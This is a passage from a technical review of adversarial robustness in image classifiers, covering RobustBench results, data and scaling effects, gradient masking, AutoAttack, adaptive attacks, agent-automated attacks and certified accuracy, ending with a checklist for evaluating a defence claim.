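All three methods work at 2/255, where the loss is still nearly linear, but at 8/255 the first two produce networks about as fragile as naturally trained ones. N-FGSM adds stronger random noise before the gradient step and doesn't clip the result back to the ball, and these changes were enough to prevent the collapse here.

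Single-step training can therefore work with the right precautions. RobustBench lists two fast methods for CIFAR-10 at 43.93% and 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to Mądry and colleagues' result with a smaller network. But the alterations to the training images have to stay close to the worst case as the network changes, or the network learns to withstand only the attack used in training.

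### The best scores so far

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking was 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) trained that network with 300 million synthetic images. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, the highest robust accuracy was 42.66%, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023).

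Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report higher scores on both datasets for a large vision transformer that the rankings don't include. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names another CIFAR-10 network as the most robust, at 75.28%, but RobustBench lists that network at 73.10% after a further attack.

RobustBench doesn't rank networks for SVHN or MNIST. The best SVHN result comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, which used 50 million generated images. On MNIST, Croce and Hein tested a network with a proven lower bound, and it does better than Mądry and colleagues' network.

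| Dataset | Source | Clean (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | tested by Croce and Hein | – | between 93.32 and 93.96 |
| SVHN | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | – | 64.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | 75.22 | 42.66 |
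| CIFAR-100 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45 | 44.07 |

All the CIFAR and SVHN figures are upper bounds from AutoAttack or slightly stronger tests. Only the MNIST network has a proof behind it.

Much of the progress on CIFAR comes from training on images generated by diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures. Without generated images or any other extra data, the best networks on RobustBench reach about 58% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 32.52% on CIFAR-100. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) still treat training on generated images as the leading method, and they add a training signal from the diffusion model's internal activity. They note that the method needs no real photographs beyond the original dataset.

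Wu and colleagues measured the effect of generated training images while keeping the model design fixed. A smaller vision transformer trained adversarially on CIFAR-10's own images kept 56.85% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. When 90% of its training images were generated, it kept 73.77%, and its clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%. Even when all of its training images were generated, it kept 73.56% under attack.

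Larger networks also help when the training is adversarial. RobustBench lists three networks from one paper, all trained with 100 million generated images. In order of increasing size, they score 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%.

### How much clean accuracy does robustness cost now?

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with published figures for naturally trained networks of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Many of the matches are only approximate. With exact matches alone, the average difference is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

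These averages include many old networks. Wu and colleagues' large transformer has 95.76% clean accuracy, slightly more than Zhang and Wang's natural CIFAR-10 network, and still keeps three quarters of its answers under attack. Robust training may still lower clean accuracy, because a natural transformer trained on the same generated images might do better.

### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, even under attack. Its accuracy on test images was about 87% without an attack but only 47% with one. As with Yang and colleagues' network, most of the failure was in generalising to new images.

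Schmidt and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Each example has d values, equal to yθ plus random noise of size σ. Here y is the label, +1 or −1, and θ is a fixed pattern whose entries have a typical size of 1. A learner can estimate the pattern by averaging n examples, each multiplied by its label:

wⱼ = θⱼ + an error of typical size σ/√n

On a clean image, the errors in the weights mostly cancel, while the correct parts add up to a score of about d. An attacker can make every weight count against the label, errors included. When the errors are larger than the pattern, the attacker can lower the score by about

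ε Σⱼ |wⱼ| ≈ 0.8 ε d σ/√n

The classifier withstands this only if n is larger than about 0.64 ε²σ². Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow like the fourth root of d, with a constant small enough that a single example suffices for 99% clean accuracy. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows like ε²√d. They prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, expected robust accuracy is close to 50%, no better than guessing. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, √d is about 55, but the constants are unspecified, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how many photographs would be needed.

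Their experiments are consistent with this. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images including its extra set, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy as they used more images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled images to 50,000 labelled ones and beat a leading network trained on labelled images alone at every budget compared.

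MNIST needs less data because its pixels are nearly black or white, so rounding them undoes small changes. In a second model with values of exactly +1 or −1, a single example is again enough if the classifier rounds first. When Schmidt and colleagues built fixed thresholds into an MNIST network's first layer, even natural training gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness at a budget of 0.1. The thresholds made no real difference on CIFAR-10, and the approach also has limits on MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues' hand-built filters failed completely against PGD.

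### Would more computing power close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted the loss with a formula of this kind:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E can vary with the quality of the generated images.

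The fit predicts that robust accuracy rises slowly and levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs. The study's best network needed a little over 10²¹. The prediction extrapolates more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the fitted data and covers one family of networks, so the exact plateau deserves little trust. The more immediate finding, that robustness improves slowly with extra computation, is much more reliable.

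To see whether the plateau was plausible, three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy was about 64%, 25 percentage points lower than on the clean versions. If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. On 39% of these, a majority of the people made the same mistake as the network.

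So at 8/255 an attack can sometimes change what a picture shows, and some of the robust network's "errors" are reasonable answers. The study is small, and its 90% isn't an upper limit for every classifier. The raters judged tiny pictures by eye, but Yang and colleagues' distances suggest that the original label is still recoverable in principle. The study also didn't test the worst case for people, since the attack targeted the network.

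Invalid images don't explain the natural networks' near-total loss of accuracy, however. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made by attacking non-robust networks fooled people only when they had little time to look. Even if a tenth of the images became invalid, a natural network would still misclassify the other nine tenths.

### What this implies for natural networks

With a WRN-28-10 and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, adversarial training reaches about 45% accuracy under attack, while natural training gets 0%. More images and larger networks raise adversarial training to about 75%. CLIP, trained on far more images but without attacks, kept only about 4%. The near-zero accuracy is therefore largely due to the natural training objective, which does not penalize changes in the network's prediction within the L-infinity ball around each image.

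Other changes to training may help a little, as random changes seemed to do for Zhang and Wang's network. Huang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the internal activity of a diffusion model, which had been trained to remove random noise and never on attacked images. The classifier resisted small changes to an image better than an ordinary network did, but needed adversarial training to be competitive against larger ones.

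The training objective explains only part of the gap between natural training and perfect robustness. Adversarial training optimizes for robustness directly, but the resulting models still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images and more than half of CIFAR-100 images under attack, mainly because robustness generalizes poorly from the training images to new ones.

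## How should the near-zero baseline be used to judge a defence?

Researchers who propose a defence usually report how much accuracy their network keeps under attack. Running the same attack on a naturally trained network of the same design helps to check this claim. A sound attack at the usual budget leaves the naturally trained network with almost no correct answers, so the test shows whether the attack works. It also gives a baseline of about 0%. Any accuracy the defended network keeps above that comes from real robustness or from a failure of the attack, and the accuracy figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

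### Testing the attack on an undefended network

The tester should attack the undefended network with the same code, budget, number of steps and step size that produced the defence's score. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 20 steps of PGD should reduce the undefended network's accuracy to a few per cent at most, and usually to 0%. The expected accuracy is higher at smaller budgets, since naturally trained networks still keep over 20% at 2/255. If the undefended network's accuracy is much higher than expected, the attack is too weak, and its result on the defended network is not evidence of robustness.

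A recent test in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fails this check. They trained classifiers by rewarding correct label guesses, then attacked CIFAR-10 networks with 250 steps of PGD, allowing changes with Euclidean length up to 7.0. A ResNet-18 trained with rewards kept 75.44% accuracy, but an ordinary, undefended ResNet-18 kept 46.08%.

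The second figure seems more likely to reflect a failed attack than smoother internal representations in deep residual networks, the explanation Zou and colleagues give. Their limit is 14 times the Euclidean budget of 0.5 usual for CIFAR-10, and the natural ResNet-50 of Ilyas and colleagues already had an accuracy of 0.0% at 0.5. The 75.44% therefore can't count as robustness until a better attack brings the ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy close to zero.

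An attack must reduce an undefended network's accuracy to nearly zero, but that isn't enough to show it can test a defence. On an undefended network, the gradient usually points towards an input the network misclassifies. A defence can make the gradient less useful to the attack without removing such inputs, and the attack then fails even though the defended network is still vulnerable.

### The case of Feature Scattering

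Zhang and Wang's defence, Feature Scattering, passed the first check but turned out much weaker than reported. It is a form of adversarial training that doesn't use labels to make the attacked images. In one gradient step, it changes the pixel values of a whole batch of training images so that the network's internal features for the altered batch differ as much as possible from those for the clean batch. The network then trains on the altered images with their true labels.

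The table gives per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The AutoAttack figure comes from Croce and Hein, and the rest from Zhang and Wang.

| Attack | Undefended | Feature Scattering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 90.0 |
| FGSM | 36.9 | 78.4 |
| PGD-20, cross-entropy | 0.0 | 70.5 |
| PGD-100, cross-entropy | 0.0 | 68.6 |
| PGD-100, Carlini and Wagner's loss | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| AutoAttack | – | 36.64 |

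The PGD attacks were well calibrated, since they reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero. Zhang and Wang also tested the defended network on images they had made by attacking other networks. Its accuracy was 89.0% on images made with an undefended network and 81.6% on images made with a second copy of the defended network. They took these results as confirmation that the robustness was real. At 70.5% accuracy, the defended network appeared to be 25.6 percentage points ahead of one trained on PGD images.

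Their own results gave reason for caution, though. Accuracy depended heavily on the loss, and on SVHN it fell from 62.9% to 52.0% when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of 20, so the 20-step attack had not converged.

AutoAttack then cut Feature Scattering's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 36.64%, about half the 70.5% reported under PGD-20. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss was much stronger when it targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, leaving 37.29% accuracy compared with 48.96% for the untargeted version. Feature Scattering seems to make the network more robust than natural training does, but less robust than ordinary PGD training, which RobustBench lists at 44.04%.

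### Defences that ended beside the undefended network

Other defences lost everything. These four are near the bottom of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, next to the undefended network:

| Entry | AutoAttack (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* | 1.35 | 90.84 |
| *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* | 0.28 | 89.16 |
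| *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* | 0.26 | 93.79 |
| *ClusTR* | 0.00 | 91.03 |
| Undefended network | 0.0 | 94.78 |

All four have lower clean accuracy than the undefended network, so these defences seem to have sacrificed accuracy for almost no gain in robustness. According to Croce and Hein, the original papers reported 32.32% under attack for the second entry and 15.5% for the third. Auto-PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss reduced these figures to 8.16% and 2.06%, so breaking the two defences took no special technique.

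### How a defence hides its errors

Gradient masking means that the gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause it, and a remedy for each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence contains a step with no derivative. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding jumps from one pattern to the next, so ordinary gradients can't pass through it. The defence's designers built a special attack, but it still left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 0.031.

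Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when computing the network's answer but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps, but it reduced accuracy to 0%.

Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random choices at test time. One defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet image, and it kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack. A gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next, so Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many choices, a method called expectation over transformation, and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

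Vanishing or exploding gradients often come from defences that run a network many times in a row, since the repeated runs act like one very deep network. PixelDefend, for instance, uses an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but BPDA reduced this to 9%. For defences that clean images in a loop, Athalye and colleagues also suggest searching only among images the loop would leave unchanged, so that the attack can skip the loop.

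In "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security", Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were meant to withstand white-box attacks but had no proofs of robustness. Seven relied on making the model's gradients less useful to an attacker. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on spoiling gradients.

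Thermometer encoding also shows why the baseline isn't always zero. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to reach 80% accuracy, but the new attack reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept nearly 50%, so adding the encoding made the network less accurate under attack. The designers had also used their weaker attack in training, and the network had learned to resist only that attack.

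### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if the gradient is guiding the attack properly:

- A single step fools more images than many steps. An iterative attack can search the same ball more thoroughly, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack, which doesn't use the network's gradients, beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker knows everything the other attacker knows and could have run the same attack.
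- Random search finds errors that the gradient attack missed. Trying 100,000 random points in the ball shouldn't beat a search that knows which way to go.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't reach 0%. It could replace the whole picture with one of another class.
- A much larger budget hardly lowers accuracy. The larger ball contains every adversarial example in the smaller one and normally many more.

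Zou and colleagues' results show the second sign. They trained a small six-layer network with rewards. PGD images made on that network left it with 48.84% accuracy, while images made on an ordinary network of the same design left it with only 8.29%. They conclude that reward training disrupts the search for adversarial examples but doesn't remove them. Under L-infinity PGD at 8/255, which follows only the gradient's sign, the reward-trained network's advantage almost disappeared, with 15.76% accuracy compared with 13.35% for the ordinary one.

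A defence can mask its gradients without producing any of these five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test despite such cases.

The signs also depend on which attacks the tester compares. In Zhang and Wang's tests, Feature Scattering showed neither of the first two signs, since FGSM was weaker than PGD and attack images made on other networks were weaker than direct attacks. But Square Attack, a stronger black-box method, later cut accuracy to 59.12%, below the 68.6% that remained after 100 steps of white-box PGD. The original black-box test was too weak to reveal the second sign.

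### Four attacks that fail in different places

AutoAttack combines four attacks so that one can succeed where another fails. Croce and Hein fixed all their settings in advance, which prevents a defence's designers from choosing weak ones:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps towards any error.
2. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, and on larger datasets they are the nine with the highest scores on the clean image.
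3. FAB minimises the size of the change, again with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image, keeps the changes that help, and may query the network 5,000 times.

Each attack runs only on the images still classified correctly after the earlier attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five defended networks. All but the last are CIFAR-10 networks. The first is the ResNet-110 with vanishing gradients from an earlier section.

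| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Feature Scattering | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

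Three of the four attacks fail badly on at least one of these networks. Cross-entropy fails on the ResNet-110 because the loss's gradient vanishes, which doesn't affect the DLR loss or FAB. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the gradient is chaotic. FAB didn't fool that network on any extra images, but Square Attack did well because it doesn't use gradients.

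The DLR attack is the most reliable of the four. Across 49 networks, it was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack, while the worst shortfalls of the others were 59 to 89 points. Combining attacks with similar scores also helps, because they often succeed on different images.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. It lowered the reported accuracy by more than ten points for 13 of the 49 networks and by more than 30 for eight. However, it isn't designed for every kind of defence. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, exclude networks with zero gradients, random behaviour or an optimisation loop at test time, because no standard test had proved reliable on them. They also ask researchers to submit stronger attacks, and AutoAttack flags results that look unreliable.

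### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a specific, finished defence. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some attempt at one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 such defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline network without the defence.

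The original tests often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the whole defence at once where they could, or picked out the one component that mattered. They also checked that increasing the loss brought the image closer to being misclassified. If the loss is badly chosen, the network can correctly classify even the image that maximises it.

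k-Winners-Take-All shows how much this can add to a standard test. AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy, and RobustBench reports that 30 restarts of Square Attack helped to lower this to 7.40%. It also cites an adaptive attack that left 0.16% on another network with the same defence.

MeanSparse is a more recent case. It is a small modification to networks that are already adversarially trained, and it suppresses small variations in their internal features around the average values. *MeanSparse* (2024) includes an adaptive attack that penalises changes to the suppressed features, and reports that this attack was stronger than 50-step PGD but that a significant gain in robustness remained.

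A defence added to a robust network should be judged against that network, because comparing it with 0% would credit the defence with robustness that was already there. On RobustBench, the best MeanSparse network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under Auto-PGD with BPDA. The drop is small, but it turns an apparent gain of 1.57 points over the network without MeanSparse, which scores 73.71%, into a loss of 0.61. In a second pair, the modified network fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the unmodified network's 71.07%.

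### Recent tests and automated attackers

AutoAttack is still in common use, sometimes in a reduced form. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, and tests only 2,500 CIFAR images, a quarter of the set. It justifies leaving out FAB by noting that FAB was much less effective on its networks. The weaker attack may overstate accuracy, and the smaller sample gives a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way at a score near 70%, so confirming small gains requires the full test.

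*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) keeps all four AutoAttack attacks and tests several perturbation budgets on 1,024 images. It repeats the advice in Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidelines to use adaptive attacks, use varied attacks and check that they have converged. AutoAttack helps with variety and convergence but can't replace an adaptive attack, because its settings are the same for every network.

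Researchers also continue to dispute established results. *Auto-ART* (2026) reviews work showing that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some choices of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting. It also covers work that challenges diffusion-based purification, which cleans an image with a diffusion model before classifying it. Earlier tests overstated this defence's robustness because they used faulty gradients and a single random cleaning run, and the defence remained vulnerable even when a vote over several runs decided the label.

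Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could automate them. The agents received the code of 51 published defence implementations and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course, and had to alter 1,000 images within the usual budget. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its clean value.

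An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat 11 of the 51 published implementations and 13 of the 24 simplified ones. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent beat 18 of the simplified implementations but did worse on the published code. With the newer model, it got 31 of the published defences to run properly, obtained gradients through 22, and made a single-step attack work on 13. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never correctly identified a fix.

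These results are for models from early 2025. AI agents have become far more capable since, so the results are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but they show that agents could already automate part of the work. The task also suits agents because anyone can check the answer by running the altered images through the network.

### Certified accuracy

All the scores above are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof rules out any error in the L-infinity ball, so it is a lower bound. One method calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit could take for any image in the ball. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed.

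RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy must lie between those figures, which differ by 40 test images. No future attack can reduce it to the level of an undefended network, whereas the top-ranked network is uncertified and has no such guarantee. But the certified network labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

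A low certified accuracy doesn't prove that a network is weak. Croce and colleagues note that certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for networks that weren't trained to make the proof succeed. A certificate also covers only a specific kind and size of input change.

### Checking a claim of 60%

Suppose two research groups, one with network A and the other with network B, each report 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 at 8/255. Network A cleans each image with a filter and passes it to a naturally trained classifier. Network B uses a new form of adversarial training with no extra data. Both networks and all their scores below are invented.

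1. **Check the claim's terms.** Confirm the dataset, the number of test images and the clean accuracy, and measure the largest pixel change to catch errors in the units. Both claims pass. B's 60% would beat the roughly 58% that the best networks without extra data reach on RobustBench, so it needs especially careful testing.
2. **Attack an undefended network.** Train the same design naturally and run the same attack code on it. It leaves 0.0%, so the test can continue. If it had left 20%, the next job would be to repair the attack.
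3. **Choose the starting point.** For A, this is the classifier without the filter, at 0%. For B, it is ordinary adversarial training with the same design and images, which keeps 45% under PGD-20. B's claimed improvement is therefore 15 points.
4. **Look for warning signs.** FGSM leaves A with 55%, less than PGD does, and images made on the undefended network leave it with 21%. A's gradients are misleading, and its robust accuracy is at most 21%. B keeps 67% and 84% in the same two tests, which raises no alarm.
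5. **Vary the attack.** Use more steps, several step sizes, restarts and a loss based on the logit margin. A stays near 60%, because all these attacks follow the same bad gradients. B falls to 54%, mostly because of the new loss.
6. **Run the full AutoAttack.** It leaves A with 12% and B with 51%.
7. **Design an attack for the defence.** For A, keep the filter when computing the answer but ignore it when computing the gradient. Accuracy falls to 0.3%. B has no added component to bypass, so the tester tries other losses and longer targeted attacks, which leave 50.6%.
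8. **Combine the results image by image.** This leaves A with 0.2% and B with 50.4%.
9. **Give the baseline the same treatment.** The ordinary adversarially trained network falls from 45% to 43% under the same set of attacks. A's filter has added no meaningful robustness. B keeps at most 50.4%, about seven points more than its baseline, and without a certificate a later attack could still reduce that lead.
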